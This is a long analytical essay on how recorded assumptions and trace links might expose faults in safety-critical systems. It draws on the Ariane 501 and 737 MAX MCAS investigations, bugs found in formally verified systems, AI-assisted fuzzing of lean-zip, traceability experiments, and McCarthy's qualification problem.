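The rocket and the aircraft can't show how often traceability works, because they were included for having failed. When engineers follow a link, find a false assumption and correct it, their work rarely appears in an accident report. The inquiry into the Ariane loss notes that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems.

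### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 broke up about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. Two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's orientation and motion. Their software was practically the same as on the previous model, Ariane 4.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), each unit converted a number related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number grew too large, the conversion failed and the standby unit shut down. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never occurred, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

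The calculation aligned the unit before launch and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

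The engineers knew that such conversions could fail. They analysed every operation that might cause an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the processor's capacity, and reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the horizontal-speed variable this was true on Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the value well below the limit for those 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times as quickly.

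The assumption was therefore true until the context changed, but it was hard to find. Partners at several contractual levels had jointly agreed which variables to protect. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no reference in the source code to the justification for this decision, and concluded that the mass of project documents had "essentially obscured" the assumption, though not deliberately, from any external review. Yet the inquiry's chairman praises the "completeness and traceability" of those documents, which suggests that a project can keep good trace data and still leave the reason for a critical line of code hard to find.

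A link from the unprotected conversion to its justification would have given an outside reviewer a good chance of finding the problem. The justification was a claim about a safety margin, so the reviewer would have asked for the calculation. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, or had fully understood which values the variable in this conversion could take after lift-off. The reviewer would therefore have found little or no support for the claim, possibly years before the flight.

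A tool that looks for edits would not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, because the guidance software had not changed. The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so no document contained a new number that conflicted with the old assumption. The move to a new rocket needed to trigger a review. The inquiry board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limits, which someone could then have compared with the new trajectory.

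Because the specification left out the trajectory, nobody tested the unit under simulated Ariane 5 flight conditions, although a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The full-system simulations could also have exposed it, but in 1992 the project decided to run them with software models instead of the real units, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified.

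Another false assumption, that errors are random hardware faults, was easy to see. The specification required each unit to stop its processor after any error. That is sensible for random hardware faults, since the other unit will probably still work, but a design error affects two identical units at the same moment. The supplier followed the specification correctly. Linking the shutdown rule to the assumption would have helped only a reviewer who doubted the assumption, which the inquiry describes as part of the Ariane programme's culture.

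Several recommendations address the record directly. In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the fifth is to identify all implicit assumptions that the code and its justification documents make about values supplied by the equipment, and to check them against the equipment's restrictions on use. A team can do this one variable at a time, as the Ariane engineers had already done with their seven. Other recommendations are to include reviewers from outside the project who consider the substance of an argument instead of checking that someone has done a verification, and to give justification documents the same attention as code.

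### The four assumptions about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up when the plane was at a steep angle to the oncoming air (a high *angle of attack*). Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. A high angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor was enough to activate it. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

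False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigation agency, lists four assumptions that Boeing told it had used when assessing the danger of unintended MCAS operation:

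- Pilots readily recognise an input they didn't command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Countering it shall not require exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot will act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by retrimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews shall follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

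Boeing used the same four assumptions for the flight controls of all its models. They were consistent with two federal regulations and with a flight test guide from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The third assumption is almost word for word from the guide. The second resembles one of the regulations, which requires a design that lets pilots counter a failure without exceptional skill. In Jackson and Zave's terms this requirement is optative, meaning that Boeing had to make it true, yet it appears in a list of assumptions. Anyone who took it as a fact would have had no reason to test it.

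In simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, and pilots responded. They could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the force on the control column. Boeing wanted to assess how pilots responded to the stabiliser movement, whatever its cause, so it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to find the right procedure amid several competing warnings.

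Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The rating set the level of safety that Boeing had to demonstrate for the supporting systems. As at Warsaw, the assumptions affected what the engineers required of the design.

The FAA asked a team that included nine foreign or regional aviation authorities for an outside opinion. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines the figures behind "immediately". FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move just over one degree in those four seconds. Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome that.

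On the Lion Air flight, the first automatic movement lasted 10 seconds, and the crew used the trim switches after it ended. On the Ethiopian flight it lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim about three seconds later. At 0.27 degrees per second, each movement came to roughly two and a half degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The three seconds date back decades, to when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. A NASA study of airline pilots had measured substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. The figure may suit a test pilot who, unlike a crew on an ordinary flight, knows which failure is coming.

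Both reports rely on preliminary information about the accidents, and the NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. But both reports support the narrower conclusion that the crews did not respond as the safety assessment assumed.

### What the regulator could see

Anyone could read the third assumption in the FAA's guide, but it was much harder to see that the MCAS rating depended on it. Boeing recorded its assumptions in internal "coordination sheets", outside its requirements database. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment without the sheets, and too late to influence the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that not all requirements were traceable, that Boeing managed assumptions separately from requirements, and that there was no obvious process for checking that the assumptions stayed valid.

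Links from the "major" rating to the four assumptions would have shown FAA engineers what the rating depended on while Boeing could still change the design. They might not have objected, though. An engineer who followed the link for the third assumption would have reached the FAA's own guide, and many people would stop there. To find the weakness, the engineer would have had to ask what evidence the guide relied on. A specialist in human performance might have asked, but the FAA had very few of them, and nobody had marked MCAS for their review.

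The FAA's staffing also limited what links could achieve. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the organisation that approved parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, and covered every Boeing programme. The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. For an office that small, a short list of assumptions attached to each hazard rating would have been far more useful than access to all of Boeing's documents.

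### Assumptions that MCAS outgrew

Boeing's analysis of combined failures covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, under which MCAS operated only at high speed, as it did on a military tanker already using it. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that the analysis needed no update because high speed was the critical case.

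The NTSB adds that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after a March 2016 decision to revise MCAS for low speeds, and that the rating stayed the same. So Boeing did reconsider the rating, but apparently did not update the written analysis or simulate the other warnings.

An ordinary tracing tool can detect this kind of change. If the MCAS requirements had been linked to the safety analysis, the tool would have flagged the analysis as suspect after Revision D, and Boeing's safety engineers would have had to review it before certification. They might still have cleared the warning by arguing that high speed was the critical case, but the tool would have recorded who made that argument and when, and an FAA engineer could have disputed it.

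Boeing also assumed that the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each MCAS activation, and so concluded that several activations were no worse than one. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements.

The clearest example of a change invalidating an assumption concerns the angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing reused its assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews respond to a false reading, without formally validating them again. But MCAS could also push the nose down in response to the same false reading, and the team found that MCAS had invalidated the old assumptions under certain conditions.

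The problem escaped review partly because nobody had changed the sensor. The rules for modified aircraft required Boeing to assess each change and the areas it affected. MCAS relied on the sensor but didn't affect it, so the sensor fell outside the assessment. The team recommended that the FAA add "areas affecting a change" to the rules. A tracing tool would need a similar rule, because it would not mark the sensor's links as suspect if it responded only to edits. Whenever a new function uses an existing component, someone should recheck what the project assumed about that component's failures.

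Even a simple number can stay in use after the assumption behind it stops being true. Boeing had to show that the aircraft was still controllable after three seconds of unwanted stabiliser movement. It used a rate of 0.2 degrees per second, the speed of the pilots' electric trim with the flaps up, and so tested a displacement of 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate, three seconds would have moved the stabiliser about 0.8 degrees. This difference probably mattered much less than the missing warnings, but a link from the 0.6-degree figure to the assumption that nothing moves the stabiliser faster than 0.2 degrees per second would have let a program find the conflict with MCAS.

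### The rules since 2019

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. The recommendation covered the 737 MAX and every other large airliner with an American certificate. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions and to require their use.

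FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule published on 27 August, revises the requirements for safety assessments of large aircraft. According to WTO's *Aviation system safety*, it took effect on 26 September and is meant to make these requirements more comprehensive and consistent. AIN (2024), an aviation news service, reports that applicants for type certification must follow the rule in their assessments. By that account, the rule alone does not reopen the assessments of airliners already in service.

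The accompanying guidance, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, has sections on justifying assumptions and on what flight crews are expected to do. NIST dates it to 30 August 2024. The previous version, from 1988, let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately, and one condition was that they had designed the warnings to minimise errors. A written justification is progress, but the coordination sheets show that its location matters too, because an auditor needs to be able to reach it from the hazard rating that depends on it.

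The other measures vary in force. Federal Register's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) is a rule proposed in January 2024, and it is not binding until the agency adopts a final version. *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*, a certification memorandum for large aeroplanes, gives manufacturers a structured method for validating their assumptions about crews. It covers how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure, which Boeing's simulator tests had made unrealistically easy.

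A working group at the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) also reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes and made 15 of its own, on topics including assumptions about crews and pilots' response times. The international team had found that Boeing's test pilots were not representative of airline pilots, and GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* points out that guidance still lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative ones. If manufacturers validate an assumption with unusually capable pilots, the evidence will be weak even if the assumption is correctly linked to the test report.

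### Sixteen faults in verified systems

False assumptions still cause failures in formally verified systems, but in different places. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for faults in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers so that the service can continue if one crashes, and the protocols that keep those copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement.

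| Where the fault was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *shim layer* connects the verified code to the operating system, the disk and the network. The shim layer, the specification and the auxiliary tools typically total only a few hundred lines, yet all 16 faults were in these parts or where the verified code met its surroundings. The team searched for protocol faults and found none, but it counted 12 in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. It warns against a direct comparison because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users, but the result is still good evidence that the proofs prevented protocol faults.

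Most of the faults in Verdi seem to have come from assumptions that nobody had noticed. The server relied on one read from the network returning a client's whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash it. It also relied on every entry in its log on disk being complete. If a computer failed halfway through writing an entry, the server crashed each time it tried to recover. When the server couldn't open a file of saved data, it treated the file as missing, so a temporary error such as too many open files could make it ignore everything in that file.

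A table of formal clauses and English sentences would have contained neither assumption. But a link from the clause "the server receives the client's request" to the code that reads from the network would have shown a reviewer where the proof relied on ordinary programming. A programmer who knew how network reads work could then have found the first fault before anyone ran the system.

Chapar is a more promising case for links, because part of the relevant assumption was already in its formal model. Chapar's proof relied on stated properties of communication between servers, and its algorithms needed a reliable network, but the servers sent updates by UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which a duplicate of an old update overwrote a newer one. A client could then read the reply to a message but not the message itself, which the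 system was meant to prevent.

The developers replied that the guarantee holds if the stated communication properties hold. That is correct, but their own code made those properties false. A trace link from the properties to the function that sends updates would have put "reliable delivery" next to "UDP", and any network programmer reviewing the code would have seen the conflict. Of the links discussed here, this one would have taken the least effort to record and would probably have been the most likely to expose the false assumption.

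The fault in IronFleet's specification resembles the Ariane assumption in that the developers knew about it but readers didn't. Networks can duplicate a request, so a server should ignore the second copy. Otherwise a request to add one to a counter might add two. IronFleet's code ignored duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, and the program still passed verification.

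The developers answered that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the consistency guarantee didn't cover duplicates. They then added a comment to the source code explaining the omission, but only after outsiders had found it. The comment is a simple trace record. From it, people who build on IronFleet can learn that the proof doesn't protect them from a later mistake in this feature.

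The team turned this discovery into a test. A program disables random pieces of code and runs the verifier again. If verification still succeeds, the disabled code may do something that no requirement asks for, like the orphaned speed limit in the warehouse cart. The program needed an average of 18 attempts to find the missing requirement when testing one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third, so a developer has to choose sensibly which functions to test.

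Chapar's specification had a plainly visible fault. A test for a photo-sharing program was supposed to check that anyone who can see a post can also see its photo, but it checked the post twice and never checked the photo, so it could not fail. A link from the test to the English sentence stating this requirement would have let a reader compare the two. *claimcheck* now tries to automate that comparison.

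The tool faults could make a verification result meaningless. IronFleet's build program read only the first message from the verifier. The prover could crash whenever the computer ran out of memory, and if a later message reported the crash, the build program missed it and accepted the code, even if the code asserted something false. A trace record would then have wrongly listed the code as "proved", so an auditor should sometimes submit a false statement to confirm that the tools reject it.

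Fonseca and colleagues chose the three systems because they were advanced, not because they had failed, but three prototypes are too few to give a general fault rate. The study also focused on source code and may have missed faults elsewhere. It did not compare projects with and without trace links, so any claim about what links would have achieved in each case is a judgement based on the details.

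### lean-zip

In a more recent case, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break it by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them make it fail. The tester gave the job to another AI agent, and first removed the theorems and documentation so that it wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. In 105,823,818 runs the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two faults outside the proof's boundary.

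One fault was in the Lean *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime requested 24 + *n* bytes of memory. This arithmetic starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, and the program could then write far more data than would fit. A specially made 156-byte archive could trigger this, and the fault affected every version of Lean up to that time.

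The other bug was in lean-zip's own code for reading archives, which no theorems cover. The code reads the size of the compressed data from the archive's header and tries to allocate that much memory. A 156-byte archive whose header gives a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashes the program. The standard unzip program first compares the size in the header with the actual file.

The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the agent attributed it largely to Lean's type system, which prevents many memory errors even in code without theorems. A test that looks for crashes also gives little evidence about whether the output is correct, which is what the theorem covers.

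The two faults differ in what a record could have done about them. The archive reader relied on the unstated assumption that the size given in the header is correct. An auditor could have found the gap without recognising that assumption, because a table of lean-zip's functions and their theorems would have shown that the code for handling untrusted files had no theorem. Anyone deciding whether to use the library could have made this check on the day of its release, without running any tests.

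A list of trusted parts would have included the runtime. But "the runtime is correct", like seL4's general item on hardware, is too general to give a reviewer anything specific to question. The condition that failed was that 24 + *n* stays below 2⁶⁴, and someone had to read the function or attack it to discover that condition.

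## Do links help reviewers find missing or wrong assumptions?

Controlled experiments compare how people perform the same task with and without links. This avoids the hindsight involved in claiming, after an accident, that a link would have exposed an assumption already known to be false. Most of the measurements come from programmers changing code, though, so applying them to auditors requires some care.

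### Changing code with and without links

Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects. Half of the tasks came with trace links. Participants sketched their solutions on paper to reduce the effect of programming skill. With links, they were on average 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions. The 50% is a relative increase, for example from four correct solutions in ten tasks to six.

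*Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?* reports an earlier experiment by Mäder and Egyed with 52 people. Links greatly improved the quality of the participants' changes and altered how they moved through the code. Everyone used the same navigation tool, so the tool can't explain these effects. Participants also benefited without any training. This is encouraging for auditors, who often have to work with project records they have only just seen.

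*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) summarises a follow-up study of medium to large open-source projects. The researchers measured how well each component's existing links supported a development activity, and found a significant relationship between this and the component's number of defects. *Preventing Defects* (Rempel and Mäder, 2017) also describes the "impact" of complete links on software quality. But a team that keeps its links complete probably reviews its code carefully too, and the careful reviewing may have prevented the defects instead. The experiments are more convincing on this point because the researchers decided which tasks had links.

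All of these studies are about writing and changing code. A programmer who wants to change how a program handles late payments is looking for code that exists, and a link can lead straight to it. An auditor can follow a link from a stated assumption to its evidence just as quickly, so links may well save auditors time too. But, as with the warehouse cart, recognising a wrong assumption takes outside knowledge, and a missing one has no link to follow. The gain in correctness may therefore extend only partly to finding wrong assumptions, and perhaps not at all to finding missing ones.

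### Inspecting a design for planted faults

An experiment by Briand, Falessi and colleagues comes closer to an audit, because participants inspected someone else's design for safety. According to Nejati's *Model-based design inspection based on traceability information models and design slicing* (2015), the work began when the researchers attended certification meetings for maritime and energy systems, such as fire and gas detectors, and collected 66 distinct problems. Links were often missing or hard to identify, and the most pressing problems concerned links between safety requirements and the software design.

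In one method, engineers link each safety requirement to the relevant parts of the design. A program uses the links to extract a *slice*, a smaller design containing only what someone needs to check that requirement. In a case study, the engineers recorded 65 links for 30 safety requirements. The slices had 70% fewer operations and 50% fewer activity steps than the full diagrams. The modelling took about 40 hours.

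The researchers planted faults in a design's structure and behaviour, then gave one group of master's students the design alone and the other group the design and the slices. The students with slices made more correct decisions, were uncertain less often and needed less effort. Links can evidently help people check a design against a stated safety requirement, although some of the benefit probably came from having much less to read.

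The planted faults were in the design, not in assumptions about the world. Suppose a gas detector has all its sensors on the ceiling because its designers assumed that leaking gas rises. The slice would show that a ceiling sensor triggers the alarm, and a student would correctly decide that the design meets its requirement. But propane is heavier than air and collects near the floor. The slice would help the student decide faster and with more certainty, but the building would be no safer. The researchers proved that a requirement that holds for a slice also holds for the whole design, but no such proof covers how gas behaves.

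### How good are the links in real projects?

*Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability* (2015) presents a way to check a project's links against its safety guideline. A program extracts from the guideline which kinds of item a project must link, then searches the project's records for missing, redundant or inconsistent links. None of the seven safety-critical systems in the evaluation fully conformed.

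Rempel's *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016) describes a similar finding from documents that manufacturers sent to the US Food and Drug Administration seeking approval for medical devices. All the manufacturers had tried to follow the agency's traceability guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some links were missing, others were redundant, and many joined items at such an unsuitable level of detail that the reason for them was very hard to see. Rempel adds that projects often create links as an afterthought, and that people make mistakes in them that nobody notices.

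Rempel also asked 13 traceability experts to rate possible problems from 1 (minor) to 5 (major). A missing link and a wrong link both averaged 3.69. The experts gave their highest rating, 4.61, to the absence of a whole type of item that the project needs. A project with no record of its assumptions seems to be a clear example. But a program that checks projects against their guidelines would report this only if the guidelines required such a record, and the aviation rules on trace data, for instance, don't require one.

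Links between a requirement and its sources, such as the minutes of a meeting, are the most likely to lead an auditor to the reason for an assumption. The evidence for these links is more limited. *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability* (2022) combines a literature review with a qualitative survey of practitioners, and concludes that the benefits depend strongly on the people, their tasks and the project. This conclusion is plausible, but it is based on people's accounts of their work, not on a measurement of what they found.

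### What people notice while writing the clauses

The participants in these experiments read existing links. Making a link to a formal clause may reveal more, because the writer has to decide exactly what each English sentence means. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot that helps people get dressed. Two researchers spent ten weeks translating 146 requirements from a hazard analysis into the restricted English of NASA's FRET tool. An expert on the robot and an expert on FRET checked every translation. Splitting some requirements and merging others left 117 distinct ones.

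Many of the gaps concerned time. One requirement was that the robot take corrective action "in a timely manner". FRET needs a definite limit, so the researchers had to ask the robot expert for one and settled on 30 seconds. Similarly, "a high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. The expert based such figures on experience from laboratory experiments.

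Unlike the word "timely", these figures are specific enough for an auditor to question. The auditor can ask whether half a minute is soon enough for someone whose arm is caught in a sleeve, and whether the people who will use the robot at home move like those in the laboratory.

Formalising a sentence can also introduce an assumption. The robot must stop "immediately" when it loses track of the user, and the formula requires it to have stopped moving in the same time step. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish that the physical robot reacts without delay. If another engineer used the formula as a fact about the robot, the proof would depend on the arm stopping instantly.

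FRET also checked whether any system could satisfy the requirements together. Four groups of safety requirements failed this check at the first time step, and similar failures appeared in three other categories. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the failures to missing assumptions about the robot's starting state. The tool therefore detected that assumptions were missing, but people still have to work out what they are.

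The links to the original sentences also let an auditor notice that a formula leaves out a requirement. One sentence requires the robot to listen for the user's voice during audio feedback, and another requires it to stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both have the same formula, which only covers what happens after the robot has detected speech. A robot with a broken microphone would satisfy the formula because it never detects speech. If the team had merged the two requirements and kept only the formula, the requirement to listen would have been lost.

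The study covers one project and has no comparison group. The researchers spent about ten hours discussing unclear requirements with the robot expert, but didn't count how many points they clarified. Two careful people might have found many of the same gaps without FRET if they had spent the same ten hours asking an expert what the requirements meant.

### Auditing requirements with a solver

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, automate some of this questioning. A language model translates requirements into formulas, and a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, looks for problems. They applied it to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood:

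| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Five independent translations of a requirement disagree | 12 of 64 requirements |
| The requirements contradict one another | no |
| A requirement already follows from the others | 2 of 64 requirements |
| A planted defect makes the requirements contradictory | 0 of 64 defects |
| A planted defect differs in meaning from the original requirement | 63 of 64 defects |

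The disagreements were often about boundaries. For example, the machine has one threshold for detecting air at flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another at "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed on which applies at exactly 200. After the language model reworded the 12 requirements, all the translations agreed. This shows that the new wording is clear, but someone who knows the machine still has to confirm that it is correct for the machine.

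The more interesting of the two redundant requirements for an auditor is that the software must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the return line to the patient falls below a lower limit. Under another requirement, this pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit. If that is true, the alarm can never sound, so the solver reported the alarm requirement as redundant.

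In Jackson and Zave's terms, the solver treated the second sentence as indicative. If the sentence is really optative, the pressure can fall too low, for instance when a tube comes loose, and the alarm exists for that case. An engineer who deleted the "redundant" requirement would remove the alarm because of an assumption nobody had decided to make. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason for a person to look at both sentences, not as proof that one is unnecessary.

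The count of 63 detected defects overstates how well the audit would work in practice. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each requirement, with a changed threshold, a weaker trigger or the wrong action. None of these made the requirements contradictory, so the audit caught them only by comparing each faulty version with the correct original, which an auditor seldom has. For example, one requirement specifies disconnection and an alarm when the dialysis fluid is colder than 33 °C, and its faulty version specifies the opposite. If the first draft had contained that mistake, the consistency check would have passed it, though a dialysis nurse would probably have spotted it at once.

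### How links could make a review worse

A table with every row filled in looks finished, so a reviewer may take it as a sign that somebody has already thought about the assumptions and spend less time looking for any that are missing.

Checking that a link exists is also much easier than checking that it is right. Anyone can confirm in a few seconds that the cart's braking rate has a test report, but finding out whether the report applies to the actual floor may mean visiting the warehouse. If managers measure progress by the number of links checked, reviewers have a strong incentive to check only that the links exist. The Ariane inquiry board evidently had this problem in mind when it asked reviewers to consider the substance of arguments.

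The remaining worry is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, and tried only triples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. The actual rule was that the numbers had to increase, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have refuted their guess. The first rule most people announced was wrong.

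A reviewer who follows links from a safety claim to its evidence sees only evidence that someone chose to support the claim. The usual link types include *justifies*, but none for evidence against a claim. Leveson has made this objection to safety cases in general. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan gives the objection some support, since it found that a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the safety case.

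None of this measures how often links mislead reviewers. In the experiment by Briand and colleagues, students with links made better decisions, so links don't generally make people careless. Reviewers without links can be just as biased, and may be just as reassured by a thick pile of unlinked documents. But the students were looking for faults in the design that the links led to, and the concern here is mainly about things that aren't linked.

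Recording doubts is one possible remedy. In *eliminative argumentation*, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, the writer lists reasons why a claim might be false and gains confidence by ruling them out. The campus shuttle's entry on pedestrian speed could include the doubt "We filmed in July, and students may run to lectures in October", which would stay open until somebody filmed in October. A reviewer who starts with the open doubts looks for problems first. However, a team that writes its own doubts may choose mostly those it can answer.

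An independent reviewer can help find missing or wrong assumptions, particularly one who lists assumptions before seeing the project's own list and so isn't influenced by it. *claimcheck* similarly hides the requirement from the model that translates the clause. Nominal independence isn't enough, though. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and was still flawed.

Reviewers might also do better with a concrete situation in which an assumption fails. Hall and Eiers tested something comparable on a language model, which had to answer 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do. When the solver rejected an answer, the model could try again up to five times:

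| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final share correct |
|---|---|
| none | 55.4% |
| the requirements that the answer violates | 80.0% |
| those requirements and a concrete counterexample | 98.5% |

Naming the violated requirement, which is roughly what a trace link does, helped a lot, and adding the counterexample helped further. Human reviewers may respond differently. Still, it would take little effort to add a counterexample such as "a student runs to a nine o'clock lecture at 6 m/s" to the shuttle's register.

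### An experiment on assumptions

A direct test would plant wrong and missing assumptions in a safety argument and vary only the links. The shuttle would be a suitable example. The researchers would write its world model, its safety argument, a register of 40 assumptions with evidence, and a description of the campus that includes the timetable, the weather and photographs of the route. They would then make four assumptions false in ways that the campus description reveals, and delete four others that the argument needs. One deleted assumption might be that passengers are sitting down when the shuttle brakes hard.

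Experienced safety reviewers would be assigned at random to four groups, all with the same documents and the same three hours:

| Group | What it gets |
|---|---|
| A | the documents and a search function, but no links |
| B | the documents with a complete set of links |
| C | the documents and an empty link table to fill in |
| D | the same as B, but only after writing its own list of assumptions |

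Comparing A with B would test whether reading links helps, and comparing B with C would test whether creating them helps more. D would show whether seeing the table first narrows people's search. Recorded doubts would be harder to test, because the researchers would have to choose the doubts and could easily reveal the answers.

The researchers would count the wrong and missing assumptions each reviewer found, and the sound ones each reviewer disputed. At the end, they would ask every reviewer to estimate how many faults were left. If complete tables create false confidence, group B should find fewer missing assumptions than group A and also estimate that fewer faults remain.

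Such an experiment is feasible for wrong assumptions. Suppose reviewers find 30% of them without links and 50% with links. If each reviewer looked for a single fault, the researchers would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With four faults each, they need fewer people, though not a quarter as many, because a reviewer who finds one fault is more likely to find the others. If that correlation is 0.2, the number per group is

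93 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 ≈ 37

Four groups would then need about 150 people, roughly twice as many as Mäder and Egyed tested.

The effect on missing assumptions could be hard to measure, because reviewers in every group may find very few of them. The researchers would need about 174 people per group to detect a fall from 10% to 5% in the share found. They could avoid this by first testing possible omissions on a few reviewers and keeping those that about half the reviewers notice. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% would need only about 37 people per group.

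On the evidence so far, group B would probably find more of the wrong assumptions than group A. It is much harder to predict which group would find more of the missing ones. The experiment can't include an omission its designers haven't thought of. Researchers planning one around seL4 in 2009 would probably not have planted the missing assumption that only a write can change a memory cell, which row-hammer attacks later showed to be false.

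## Can a list of assumptions ever be complete?

Checking every entry in an assumption register doesn't show whether any assumptions are missing. A computer can largely determine this for the formal part of a safety argument, but in the 1970s and 1980s John McCarthy and Brian Cantwell Smith gave reasons to doubt that anyone can do so for the part about the world.

### The list a computer can print

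A theorem depends on axioms, the hypotheses in its statement and the definitions of its terms, and there are finitely many of each. In Lean, the command "#print axioms" lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises readers to accept only three standard axioms. Any other entry means that the proof has a gap, relies on compiled code or uses an axiom that somebody added.

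The command leaves out hypotheses and definitions. A theorem that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes 3 = 4 can be proved without axioms, so the command lists none, and a reader has to spot the false assumption in the theorem's statement. Assumptions in definitions are even easier to overlook. If the warehouse cart's engineer *defines* its stopping distance as *v*²/8, the assumption that the brakes slow it at 4 metres per second squared is neither an axiom nor a hypothesis.

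Still, an auditor can read all three in full, and a valid proof shows that together they imply the formal requirement. But the definitions may not match a real cart in a real warehouse, and the conditions under which they do may not be written down anywhere, because a model contains nothing about what its author left out.

### The boat and the hawk

McCarthy, a founder of AI research, met this difficulty when trying to write common sense as logical sentences. One such sentence might be that people who get into a boat and row across a river end up on the other side. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy points out that this is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. Even with those exceptions added, a critic can demand another, such as a hawk dropping a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. McCarthy called this difficulty the *qualification problem*.

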